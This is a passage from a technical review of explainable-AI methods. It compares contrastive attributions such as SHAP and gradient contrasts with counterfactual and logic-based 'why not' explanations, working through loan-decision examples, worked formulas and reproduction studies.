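With hundreds of classes, the person asking may have no particular foil in mind. Wang and Wang therefore compare the predicted class with all the others at once. Their method works with gradients, which a network computes by back-propagation, working backwards from an output to the input. Write y for the logits, p for the probabilities and t for the class to be explained. Raising a class's own logit raises its probability, and raising a rival's logit lowers it:

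$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_s} = -p_t\,p_s$$

The chain rule combines these into the gradient of the probability with respect to the input:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl[\nabla y_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla y_s\Bigr], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

The bracket subtracts a weighted average of the rivals' logit gradients from the gradient of the class's own logit, where the weights α are the rivals' shares of the remaining probability. The gradient of a softmax probability is therefore already a contrastive explanation, and it gives the most weight to the most likely rivals.

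In the three-outcome example, the probabilities are about 57% for "deny", 35% for "refer" and 8% for "approve". This gives "refer" a weight of 0.82 and "approve" a weight of 0.18. Applying these weights to the SHAP values for the logits gives income 0.40 and debt 0.83. (Running SHAP on the probability would give different numbers, because softmax is not linear.) Income no longer drops out, because the foil is now a blend of two outcomes. The plain subtraction would be better for an applicant who wanted to know only about referral.

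Wang and Wang complain that researchers routinely confuse logits with probabilities. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how the choice between them affects attributions for a language model answering 120 questions. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, to attribute the same output tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt using each token's logit, probability and log-probability. The rank correlation between the resulting orderings of the prompt's tokens was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for probability and log-probability, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Two reports on the same prediction could name different words as the most important because their developers had picked different outputs to explain.

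### Testing the method, and repeating the tests

Wang and Wang tested their method in two ways. They first took nine image classifiers and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They changed every pixel slightly in the direction that an explanation indicated. Changes that followed the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy the most. Raising the class's logit did not reliably raise its probability, because the other classes' logits could rise too.

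The second test used image collections of similar-looking birds, aircraft, dishes, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang kept only images on which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each image they drew a heatmap with GradCAM, a gradient-based method that marks the regions counting for and against a class, then blurred one kind of region or the other. The table shows the results for the second most likely bird species. Its share of the top two species' combined probability started at 0.290.

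| Regions left unblurred | Ordinary GradCAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Those marked as favouring the second species | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Those marked as counting against it | 0.418 | 0.137 |

With ordinary GradCAM, which regions stayed sharp made almost no difference. The supposedly unfavourable regions even raised the second species' share slightly more than the favourable ones. Most of the bird's features presumably suit both species, so a map for one species alone can't separate the two.

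Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. In their bird test, the second species' share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary GradCAM and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast, close to the original figures. They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, which they attributed to undocumented differences in how the images were drawn.

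They also corrected errors in the paper. Wang and Wang confirmed to them that the limit on the pixel nudges had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. The published equation for keeping the nudges within that limit was wrong, and the paper omitted the bird classifier's use of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales values inside the network. None of these errors overturns the results, but together they made the experiments hard to repeat.

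A more serious limitation is that the contrast almost disappears when the classifier is confident. Eriksson and colleagues reran the bird test on images where the second species had a probability below 0.1. The top species' probability averaged 0.985, and keeping only the regions that favoured it gave 0.981 with the ordinary method and 0.979 with the weighted one. They suggest that when there are many unlikely rivals and none stands out, the rivals largely cancel one another in the weighted average. But people are especially likely to ask why a model didn't choose the right answer when it is confidently wrong. For that question, it makes more sense to name the right answer as the foil and subtract its logit.

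Eriksson and colleagues also found the main results unsurprising. The tests measure changes in probability, and the weighted contrast is the gradient of that probability, so it should outperform a method that starts from the logit. The experiments confirm that the two kinds of map differ and that the contrastive one separates similar classes, but they don't show that seeing the contrastive map helps people understand a prediction better.

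How much the foil matters depends on how similar it is to the fact. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets the user name the foil and back-propagates a measure of the mismatch between the two classes. To explain why a picture showed a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, the method highlighted the neck. When a picture of a bull mastiff was tested against all 999 other ImageNet classes, most foils produced the same map, centred on the dog's face. The map changed for similar classes, such as the boxer, for which it highlighted the snout. The evidence is a few chosen pictures without any measurements, but the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that naming a foil is most useful when the model nearly chose that foil.

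### Projecting onto the direction that separates fact from foil

Jacovi and colleagues apply the same idea inside the network. Just before its final step, a typical classifier has turned the input into a long list of numbers, a vector h. Each class has a weight vector w, and its logit is the product of w and h. The gap between fact and foil therefore depends on a single direction,

$$u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$$

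and the fact beats the foil exactly when u·h is positive. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it can't explain why one of them is higher. Jacovi and colleagues remove it by projecting h onto u:

$$C(h) = \frac{u\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,h$$

To find out which features matter for the contrast, they mask some words or erase a concept such as gender from h, and measure how far the fact's share of the two classes' combined probability falls. A fall of 0 means the feature did not help the fact against this foil, and a fall close to 1 means the fact depended on it almost entirely.

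They tried this on a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. Such models are known to rely on a shortcut, predicting entailment when the sentences share many words. The new measure showed that word overlap favoured entailment over "neutral" by 0.433, but over "contradiction" by only 0.006.

Another model predicted people's professions from short biographies. The largest effect of gender was on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", at 0.804, and the next largest, "professor" over "teacher", was only 0.225. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. An ordinary attribution might show that gender affected a prediction of "paralegal", but an auditor would also want to know that it did so mainly by ruling out "attorney", a better-paid job in the same field.

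The method handles one foil at a time and, unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, needs access to the network's internals. When it erases a concept, it removes only the information that a linear rule could pick up from h. If erasing a concept changes nothing, the final layer did not use it in linear form, but earlier layers may have.

### Foil trees

In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) propose a local surrogate for users without access to the model's internals. It has the foil built in and uses a small decision tree instead of LIME's linear formula. They object to comparing separate ranked lists of features for the fact and the foil, because a feature can have the same rank in both lists and still work quite differently in each.

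1. Take the foil from the user's question, or use the second most likely class.
2. Collect or generate cases around the input and label each one according to whether the model assigns it to the foil class. Nearby cases get more weight.
3. Fit a decision tree that separates the foil class from everything else.
4. Find the leaf (an end point of the tree) that contains the input, and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil.
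5. Report the conditions that lead to the foil's leaf and that the two leaves do not share.

For the denied applicant, the result might be "for a referral, debt would have to be below 3". This is more informative than an attribution of 0.7 because it gives a direction and a threshold.

van der Waa and colleagues tested the trees on three small data sets (irises, diabetes and heart disease) with four types of model each. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average. The trees agreed with the models they imitated at an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the diabetes data, however, the method sometimes found no difference at all between fact and foil. The nearest leaf can also be a poor one that covers few cases or misclassifies many of them, and the researchers did not test the explanations on people. The condition describes the tree, so an applicant who met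 it would still have no guarantee that the bank's model would agree.

### Why a language model chose one word over another

Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so they have far more possible foils than most classification tasks. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually point to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows. Attributing the gap in score between "barking" and "crying" highlights "dog", while using "walking" as the foil highlights "stop".

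Yin and Neubig tested their method on grammar, where the right evidence is known. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 types of sentence and two models, contrastive attributions generally matched the known evidence better than ordinary ones, which did not always do better than random numbers. They also report that contrastive explanations helped people predict which of two words a model had chosen. That task suits the method because the explanations compared the same two words.

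Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found a much smaller difference. Contrastive and ordinary attributions largely agreed across four text-classification data sets, three families of model and three attribution methods. They also asked people to mark the words that justified a label in 100 biographies, with and without a stated alternative. People marked largely the same words in both settings, and the models' attributions matched those words equally well in both. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. The two studies are compatible if the benefit of contrastive attributions depends on how many things an ordinary attribution has to explain at once. A next-word prediction involves grammar, topic and tone, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of labels.

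More recently, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined real errors from four benchmarks, which cover instruction-following (IFEval), tasks for AI agents (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus). The fact was the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed this token and human annotators checked it. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that would have corrected the error. A version of LRP then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input tokens.

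In one case, the user asked for an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With " and" as the foil, the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction, which should have counted against the comma, did not do so in this model but clearly did in a larger one.

The main difficulty was finding a foil. Tan and colleagues obtained usable pairs of tokens for 20.8% of the failures on IFEval, 17.0% on GAIA2, 40.7% on MATH and 19.6% on EvalPlus. On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded about two thirds of all failures because no single replacement token met their requirements. Asking about one token makes little sense when an answer goes wrong gradually, or when the model could not have finished the task from any starting point.

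Where a pair existed, the input attributions revealed a cause in most cases on three of the benchmarks. On MATH, many errors remained unexplained. For example, one model wrote 0 instead of 1 while calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, and no word in the prompt explains that arithmetic error. Whether an attribution reveals a cause is also a matter of judgement. Two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases but only about half of the MATH and EvalPlus cases before they discussed their criteria. After discussion, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

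Tan and colleagues also replaced the foil with other plausible tokens in 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same. This should reassure anyone worried about picking the wrong foil, but it also means that much of the explanation did not depend on the foil.

### Why this does not tell anyone how to get Q

In another test, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked input tokens one at a time in 60 failures. On average, the wrong token stopped being the model's first choice after 1.7 tokens were masked, compared with 3.7 for a simple gradient method. So the attributions found tokens that the error depended on. But they counted any move away from the wrong token as a success, whether or not the model then chose the right one.

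Supporters of contrastive attribution mostly accept this limit. Yin and Neubig ask why the model chose the target instead of the foil, and they distinguish this from the counterfactual question of how to change the input to make the foil more likely. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Wang and Wang made a similar distinction when reviewers asked why they had not compared their method with others that change the input.

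For the denied applicant, income can contribute nothing to "deny rather than refer" even though a small rise in income would change the decision. Suppose the model adds 1 point to "deny" for any income below 2, and 1 point to "refer" for any income below 4. The applicant earns 1.9, and everyone in the baseline earns more than 4. Income then gets 1.0 for both outcomes and 0 for the contrast, as in the table. But if the applicant's income rose to 2, "deny" would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, "refer" would stay at 1.5, and the bank would refer the application to a person.

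## The view that a why-not answer must name changes that flip the decision

In the last example, income got an attribution of 0, although a small rise in income would have changed the decision. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that attribution is the wrong kind of answer to "why not Q?" They think the person asking wants to know what would have had to be different for Q to happen, and that no list of weights contains that information, whichever foil it uses.

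### Explaining the decision instead of the score

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han argue this for systems that make business decisions. They start by distinguishing a model's score from the decision based on it. A lender's model may estimate the probability that an applicant will default, but the lender might accept a fairly high risk if the interest rate is high enough. A company with a promotional offer might multiply the probability that a customer will buy by the predicted amount they would spend, and send the offer only to customers above some cut-off. A feature can change one of these scores a lot without changing the decision.

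Their own definition therefore refers only to the decision. For each feature, someone first picks a replacement value, such as the average. Write C(I) for the decision on case I, and I′(E) for the same case with replacement values for the features in the set E. The set E explains the decision if

$$C(I'(E)) \neq C(I) \quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E')) = C(I)\ \text{ for every proper subset } E' \subset E$$

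The first condition requires that replacing all the features in E changes the decision, and the second that replacing only some of them does not. A set E that meets both conditions is a counterfactual explanation in which each feature can change to only one value.

Their search procedure for such sets only needs to query the system and read its score. It starts with the replacements that lower the score most, combines them until the decision changes, and then drops any that are unnecessary. The user can also assign penalties to changes. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, "you would not have had this warning if you were a woman" may be true, but it doesn't help him decide what to do. Giving sex an infinite penalty restricts the search to changes he could make, such as changes in daily habits.

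The procedure suits some why-not questions better than others. Fernández-Loría and colleagues apply it mainly to decisions that a system makes only when it has evidence for them, such as flagging a card payment as suspicious, so removing the evidence reverses the decision. A customer who asks why they did *not* get an offer is asking about the default decision, and often the answer is just that the system did not have enough evidence to decide otherwise.

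### Three decision rules with the same weights

Fernández-Loría and colleagues make their case against importance weights with three small examples. Each has three features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and the system acts if the score is at least 1. In the case to be explained, all three features are present. The first scoring rule is

$$Y = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

which gives 22. With absent features set to 0, A3 adds 20 to the score if it arrives last, 10 if it arrives second and nothing if it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 10. A1 adds 1 if it arrives before A3 and 11 if it arrives after, which averages 6, and A2 gets 6 in the same way.

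A3 has the largest weight, but it can't affect the decision. If A1 or A2 is present, the score is already at least 1 without A3. If both are absent, A3 has nothing to multiply and the score is 0.

One possible fix is to run SHAP on the decision, coded as 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. A1 and A2 then get 0.5 each and A3 gets 0. These weights are correct, but two quite different rules produce the same ones.

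| Scoring rule | When the system acts | SHAP values for the decision | Removals that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 | A1 or A2 is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A1 and A2 together |
| A1·A2 | A1 and A2 are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A1 alone, or A2 alone |
| A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3 | Exactly one of A1 and A2 is present without A3, or all three are present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A1 alone, A2 alone, or A3 alone |

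Under the third rule, removing A3 reverses the decision, as removing A1 does, but A3's SHAP value is 0. Across the six orders of arrival, A3 raises the output by 1 twice, lowers it by 1 twice and leaves it unchanged twice, so its contributions cancel out.

The third rule is contrived, but the first two are "or" and "and", which are both common in real systems. Someone who wants to reverse the decision has to change two things under the first rule and only one under the second. A better baseline would not help them, because the baseline here is already a single case with the opposite outcome, as supporters of contrastive SHAP recommend.

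### The same effects in credit data

To see whether this happens outside toy examples, Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 three-year Lending Club loans at 13% interest. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features. A simulated lender then refused every application with a predicted default probability above 23%. The researchers computed SHAP values for the decision to refuse, not for the predicted probability, so the comparison does not confuse the two.

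In one example, the loan amount had the largest weight in all four refused applications. Loan 1 was for $28,000, about $16,000 above the average, and had six counterfactual explanations. One was the loan amount alone, and the other five combined a below-average income with something else, such as a short credit history. Loan 4 had the same most important features according to SHAP, but it had 15 counterfactual explanations, and the only one it shared with Loan 1 was the loan amount.

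They then restricted Loan 4 to two features the applicant could plausibly change, the loan amount and income. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and either change alone would have secured the loan. When they lowered the lender's cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5. An applicant who saw only the weights could not tell whether one change would be enough or both were needed.

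In the second case study, a fictitious firm advertises to Facebook users who are probably over 50, judging by which of 10,822 pages they have liked. One targeted user was 34 and had liked 64 pages. Five runs of SHAP produced five different rankings of the top three pages, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all of them. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found that the firm would not have targeted this user if they had not liked Paul McCartney's page. Removing the like for Elvis Presley's page, or for any one of several others, would also have changed the decision. The speeds are not quite comparable, because the search looks for a few short explanations while SHAP estimates a weight for every page.

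In the third, a veterans' organisation asks for donations by post. One model estimates the probability that a household will donate, and another estimates the amount. The system multiplies the two estimates and selects the 5% of households with the highest results. For one selected household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of the amount, yet it was part of all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write to that household.

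These studies show that the two kinds of explanation can differ on realistic data. They compare only outputs, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave the question of how people understand and use the explanations to later research.

### Replacement values are a baseline too

Counterfactual explanations of this type depend on their replacement values much as SHAP depends on its baseline. The applicant in the first loan example scored 5 and needed 8. With averages as the replacement values, the refusal has two explanations. Raising income to the average of 5 gives a score of 9, and so does raising history to the average of 6. Neither explanation includes the missed payment, for the same reason that SHAP gave it 0.

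Fernández-Loría and colleagues' own results show that somebody still has to choose a comparison. Instead of averages, they tried values predicted from the applicant's other features, using only applicants whom the lender would have accepted. The $28,000 request was only $123 higher than expected for similar accepted applicants, but the applicant's income was $32,568 lower. The number of explanations for Loan 1 fell from six to one, the low income. The researchers suggest that averages may suit a manager or investor who wants to know why an application failed, and that predicted values may suit the applicant.

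### "Why?" and "why not?" in logic

Researchers in logic-based explanation avoid this choice by considering every value that a feature could take. They use two definitions. Let v be the input and κ(v) the model's prediction for it. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a minimal set X of features such that

$$\forall x:\ \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\bigr) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

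As long as the features in X keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the others. A logic-based contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set Y such that

$$\exists x:\ \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y\bigr) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v)$$

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features Y such that some change to them, with all other features held fixed, gives a different prediction. "Minimal" means that this no longer holds if any feature is dropped from Y. A CXp is an answer to "why not?", whereas an abductive explanation (AXp) is an answer to "why?".

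For the applicant who scored 5, income, history and missed payments are each a CXp on their own, so the explanation again includes the missed payment. The only AXp contains all three features, because if any one of them were left free, it could take a value that leads to approval.

A different lending rule shows how the two kinds of explanation are related. Suppose a bank approves anyone with no missed payments, and anyone with both a high income and a long credit history. It therefore refuses an applicant with a missed payment, a low income and a short history.

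- The CXps are {missed payment} and {income, history}. Changing either set would secure approval.
- The AXps are {missed payment, income} and {missed payment, history}. Either set guarantees refusal.

Each AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every CXp and would no longer do so if it lost any feature. Changing the features in a CXp can turn a refusal into an approval, so guaranteeing refusal requires fixing at least one feature from every CXp. Each CXp is likewise a minimal hitting set of the AXps.

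Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this for any model that can be expressed in logic, building on Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis from the 1980s. It follows that a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. Such features are called relevant, and all others are irrelevant. It also follows that any feature that can flip the decision alone must be in every AXp, as the missed payment is here.

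The theorem covers the question "why not anything else?" but not questions about a named foil, such as "why not a referral?" when the bank could also approve. Ignatiev and colleagues describe how to search for a CXp that leads to a particular outcome, but the duality with AXps no longer applies. The two questions are the same when the decision is yes-or-no.

A CXp lists the features that have to change but not their new values, and the only value that works might be one that no real applicant could have. Because counterfactual explanations have other weaknesses too, some researchers combine them with attributions.

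### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

These definitions let critics state precisely what they think is wrong with SHAP. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a decision tree with three features and four classes, labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7. The tree predicts class 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1. When feature 1 equals 0, it predicts class 0, 4 or 7, depending on the other two features. In the input to be explained, feature 1 equals 1, so the tree predicts class 1.

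Only feature 1 can change this prediction. It is the only CXp and the only AXp, and the other two features are irrelevant. The SHAP values are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3.

The zero comes from the value function, which here is the average class label over all inputs that match the known features, with every combination of feature values equally likely.

| Features already known | Average label before learning feature 1 | Average label after | Change | Weight |
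|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| Feature 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Feature 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

Learning feature 1 determines the prediction in every row. But sometimes it lowers the average label to 1 and sometimes it raises it to 1, and the weighted changes add up to exactly 0. Feature 3 gets −0.5 because learning it lowers the average label while feature 1 is still unknown.

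Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP's scores can mislead people about which features matter, and that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on them. There are several ways to challenge this sweeping conclusion.

### Does the example depend on its class labels?

The calculation treats the tree's class labels as quantities, although they are only names, so a class called 7 raises the average more than a class called 4. If the question is "why class 1 rather than any other class?", the natural output to explain is 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class. Feature 1 alone determines that output, so its SHAP value is 0.5 and the other two features get 0, which removes the fault.

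In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) acknowledge the objection that treating classes as numbers makes their classifiers somewhat artificial, and they offer examples without class labels. In one, the model has two features, each between −0.5 and 1.5, and outputs a real number. If feature 1 is at least 0.5, the output is feature 1. Otherwise the output is feature 2 minus 2 when feature 2 is below 0.5, and feature 2 plus 1 when it is not. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and changing feature 2 alone never changes it. Yet feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 gets 0.5. Létoffé and colleagues describe a similar model whose output has no sudden jumps.

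The fault can also arise in ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, where an average of 0s and 1s is a meaningful probability. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four features. Its CXps are {2} and {1, 4}, the same pattern as in the lending rule with two routes to approval, and feature 3 is irrelevant. The SHAP values for features 1 to 4, calculated from the paper's table of the classifier's outputs, are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. SHAP therefore gives the irrelevant feature a nonzero score and gives zero to feature 4, which is part of one of the two ways to change the decision.

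Such classifiers provably exist for any number of features above two or three. But the proof uses classifiers built for the purpose and assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so it does not establish how often the fault occurs in models trained on real data. In the four-feature example, SHAP still ranks feature 2, the only feature that can flip the decision alone, first by a wide margin.

### Is SHAP answering a different question?

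Another reply is that SHAP is meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, not to identify what can flip a decision. In the model with two numerical features, the average output is 0.5. Learning that feature 2 equals 1, without knowing feature 1, raises the expected output to 1.5. So a SHAP value of 0.5 is a correct answer to a question about expectations.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this. They write that their argument is "not an indictment" of methods for measuring feature importance, since nobody designed those methods to explain decisions. Marques-Silva and colleagues are more critical. They call a score misleading if it is nonzero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one. SHAP is misleading by that definition, but the definition rests on the assumption that a score should reflect what can change the prediction, which is the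 point in dispute.

For a why-not question, though, the critics have the stronger argument, because anyone who defends SHAP by pointing to its purpose in effect concedes that it does not show the applicant what would have changed the decision.

### Shapley values with a different value function

Critics of SHAP do not necessarily want to abandon Shapley values. Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function and propose replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency:

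$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only in the orders of arrival where it completes a set that guarantees the prediction. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, crediting a voter whenever they turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

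The corrected scores for the decision tree's three features are 1, 0 and 0. In Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, feature 2 gets 2/3, features 1 and 4 get 1/6 each, and the irrelevant feature 3 gets 0. The class labels no longer affect the scores, because the test depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

The correction does not answer every objection that Fernández-Loría and colleagues raise to importance weights. Under the third of their three rules, every feature now scores 1/3, which is an improvement. But the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under both "A1 or A2" and "A1 and A2". The new value function identifies which features can play a part in changing the decision, but the applicant still can't tell from the scores whether one change would be enough or whether they need two.

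Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, also point out that the sufficiency test treats all insufficient sets alike, although one may rule out many more prediction-changing inputs than another. In their three-feature example, any two features guarantee the prediction, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. The CXps {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, however, cover one, four and two prediction-changing inputs respectively. Their newer method divides the inputs each CXp covers equally among its features, so features 1, 2 and 3 are credited with 2.5, 1.5 and 3 of the seven inputs. Even researchers who agree that scores should reflect what can change a prediction therefore have several scores to choose from.

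### How far SHAP and the corrected scores disagree

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on 50 cases from each of ten tabular data sets and 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Checking sufficiency against every possible input would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample. In these tests, they gave it the same inputs that SHAP had drawn.

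They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, limited to the top five features and with most weight on the first few. The overlap averaged 0.84 on iris, a small data set with four features, and 0.70 and 0.53 on two data sets with six. It averaged 0.37 on census data with 14 features, 0.05 on a data set with 85, and 0 on the digits.

Létoffé and colleagues, who describe the same experiments, report "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is a fair description of the digits results but not of the iris results. The earlier paper also calls it surprising that the overlap is never 1, but the overlap cannot reach 1 with these settings. Two identical top-five lists score about 0.97, and with only four features the maximum is about 0.94. The highest overlaps in the results reach those limits, so in some cases the two tools gave identical lists.

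When the tools disagree, the experiments also can't show which is right, because they use the corrected scores as the standard. Those scores are guaranteed only for the sample. A set of features counts as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it, which is more likely to happen by chance as the number of features grows. Some of the disagreement on the larger data sets may therefore come from nuSHAP's sample rather than from SHAP.

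### An earlier finding that SHAP and CXps overlap

In 2020, before this line of criticism began, Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues reported a "strong correlation" between SHAP and contrastive explanations. The finding appears to favor SHAP, but its significance depends on what they measured.

They trained boosted trees (an ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to tell real MNIST digits from computer-generated fakes. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels that occurred in the 100 smallest CXps, about 60 pixels on average out of 784. They then compared these with the same number of pixels with the largest absolute SHAP values. The average overlap was 40%. In a second experiment, with a model that distinguished 3s from 5s, the sets had about 38 pixels each and the overlap was 60%.

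If SHAP had picked pixels at random, the expected overlap would have been about 8% in the first experiment and 5% in the second, so the agreement is clearly not a coincidence. But these baselines are too low because they assume a choice from all 784 pixels, and neither method should select a pixel that the model never uses. The model for 3s and 5s had 50 trees of depth 3, which can use at most 350 pixels, so a fairer estimate of the overlap expected by chance in that experiment is at least 11%.

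This also measures only the overlap between two sets of pixels, not their order within each set. In the first experiment, 60% of SHAP's top pixels were not in the small CXps. Someone who used the SHAP ranking to guess which pixels could flip the prediction would do much better than chance but still be wrong more often than right, although some of the 60% may belong to larger CXps that the experiment did not count.

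The CXps helped explain the SHAP results. SHAP gave high scores to pixels at the edge of the image, which seemed odd for a model that judges digits. Many of these pixels turned out to be CXps of size one, meaning that changing any one of them was enough to change the prediction. The fake images often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the model had learned to detect them.

### Computing cost and access to the model

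Logic-based explanations come with a guarantee, but they require translating the model into logical formulas and running a solver on them. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for boosted trees on six tabular data sets, with 50 trees of depth 3 for each class. They found every AXp and CXp for every case. The average time per case was between 0.1 and 3 seconds on five of the data sets. On the sixth, a German credit data set, it was 17 seconds, and the slowest case took more than three minutes. Each credit decision had an average of 59 AXps and 67 CXps, too many to list in a refusal letter.

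For some types of model, including single decision trees, algorithms can find an explanation in time that grows only moderately with the model's size. Neural networks are much harder to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, made the problem easier by considering only inputs within a set distance of the original. They still needed about 16 minutes on 30 processors to find one CXp for the largest digit-recognition network they tested, and a simpler search without parallel processing did not finish within four hours. The resulting explanations contained 572 of the 784 pixels on average, even though each was minimal, meaning that no pixel could be dropped.

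Computing time is therefore a serious objection for image models and a weak one for a typical credit model, where a few seconds per refusal is acceptable. Access is more of an obstacle, because a bank can translate its own model into logic but an applicant or a consumer group usually can't obtain the model. With permission to submit queries, they could run LIME, SHAP or the search that Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose, if the system also reveals its score. They could also look for AXps and CXps in a sample of the answers. A change that flips the decision in such a sample is real, because the model has produced the other outcome, but a set of features that appears to guarantee the refusal may fail to do so on the next application.

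## The view that attributions and counterfactuals should be combined

Some researchers combine counterfactual explanations with attributions because a change that provably flips a decision may still be of little use to the person who hears about it. The loan applicant with a score of 5 could have reached 8 with more income, a longer history or one fewer missed payment, and the bank has to choose which to mention. The applicant may be unable to make the change, or may make it and find that the bank has updated its model. These researchers use LIME or SHAP to search for changes, compute attributions from counterfactuals, or give people both kinds of explanation.

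### Many counterfactual explanations for one refusal

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They describe the ideal explanation as the smallest change that produces a different result, but acknowledge that "smallest" depends on how one measures distance, and that several varied explanations will often be more informative than the closest one.

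Measuring distance requires a common scale for features as different as income and time in a job. The usual method divides each feature by its typical spread in the training data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls this somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's perspective. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000. If an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more or one more year, the first lender would report the extra year as the smaller change and the competitor would report the extra income, though neither would know which the applicant would find easier.

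*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to run several methods and select from the pooled results. This still requires someone to choose the selection criteria.

That choice can let the explainer hide things. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job who is refused a loan. She would have got it if she had been a man earning €3,000 more, or if she had been a year older with a permanent job and earned €1,000 more. The explanation that mentions gender is better if the lender counts changed features, because it changes two instead of three. The other is slightly better on a standard measure of distance, at 1.025 against 1.044. A lender who wants to conceal the role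 of gender can look at both explanations first and then announce whichever measure favours the one that omits it.

An auditor would have trouble proving this. In one test on census data, Hinns and colleagues secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to minimise the number of changed features. The first ten cases showed no discrepancy. In eight of the first 100, the secret rule produced a worse explanation than the stated rule.

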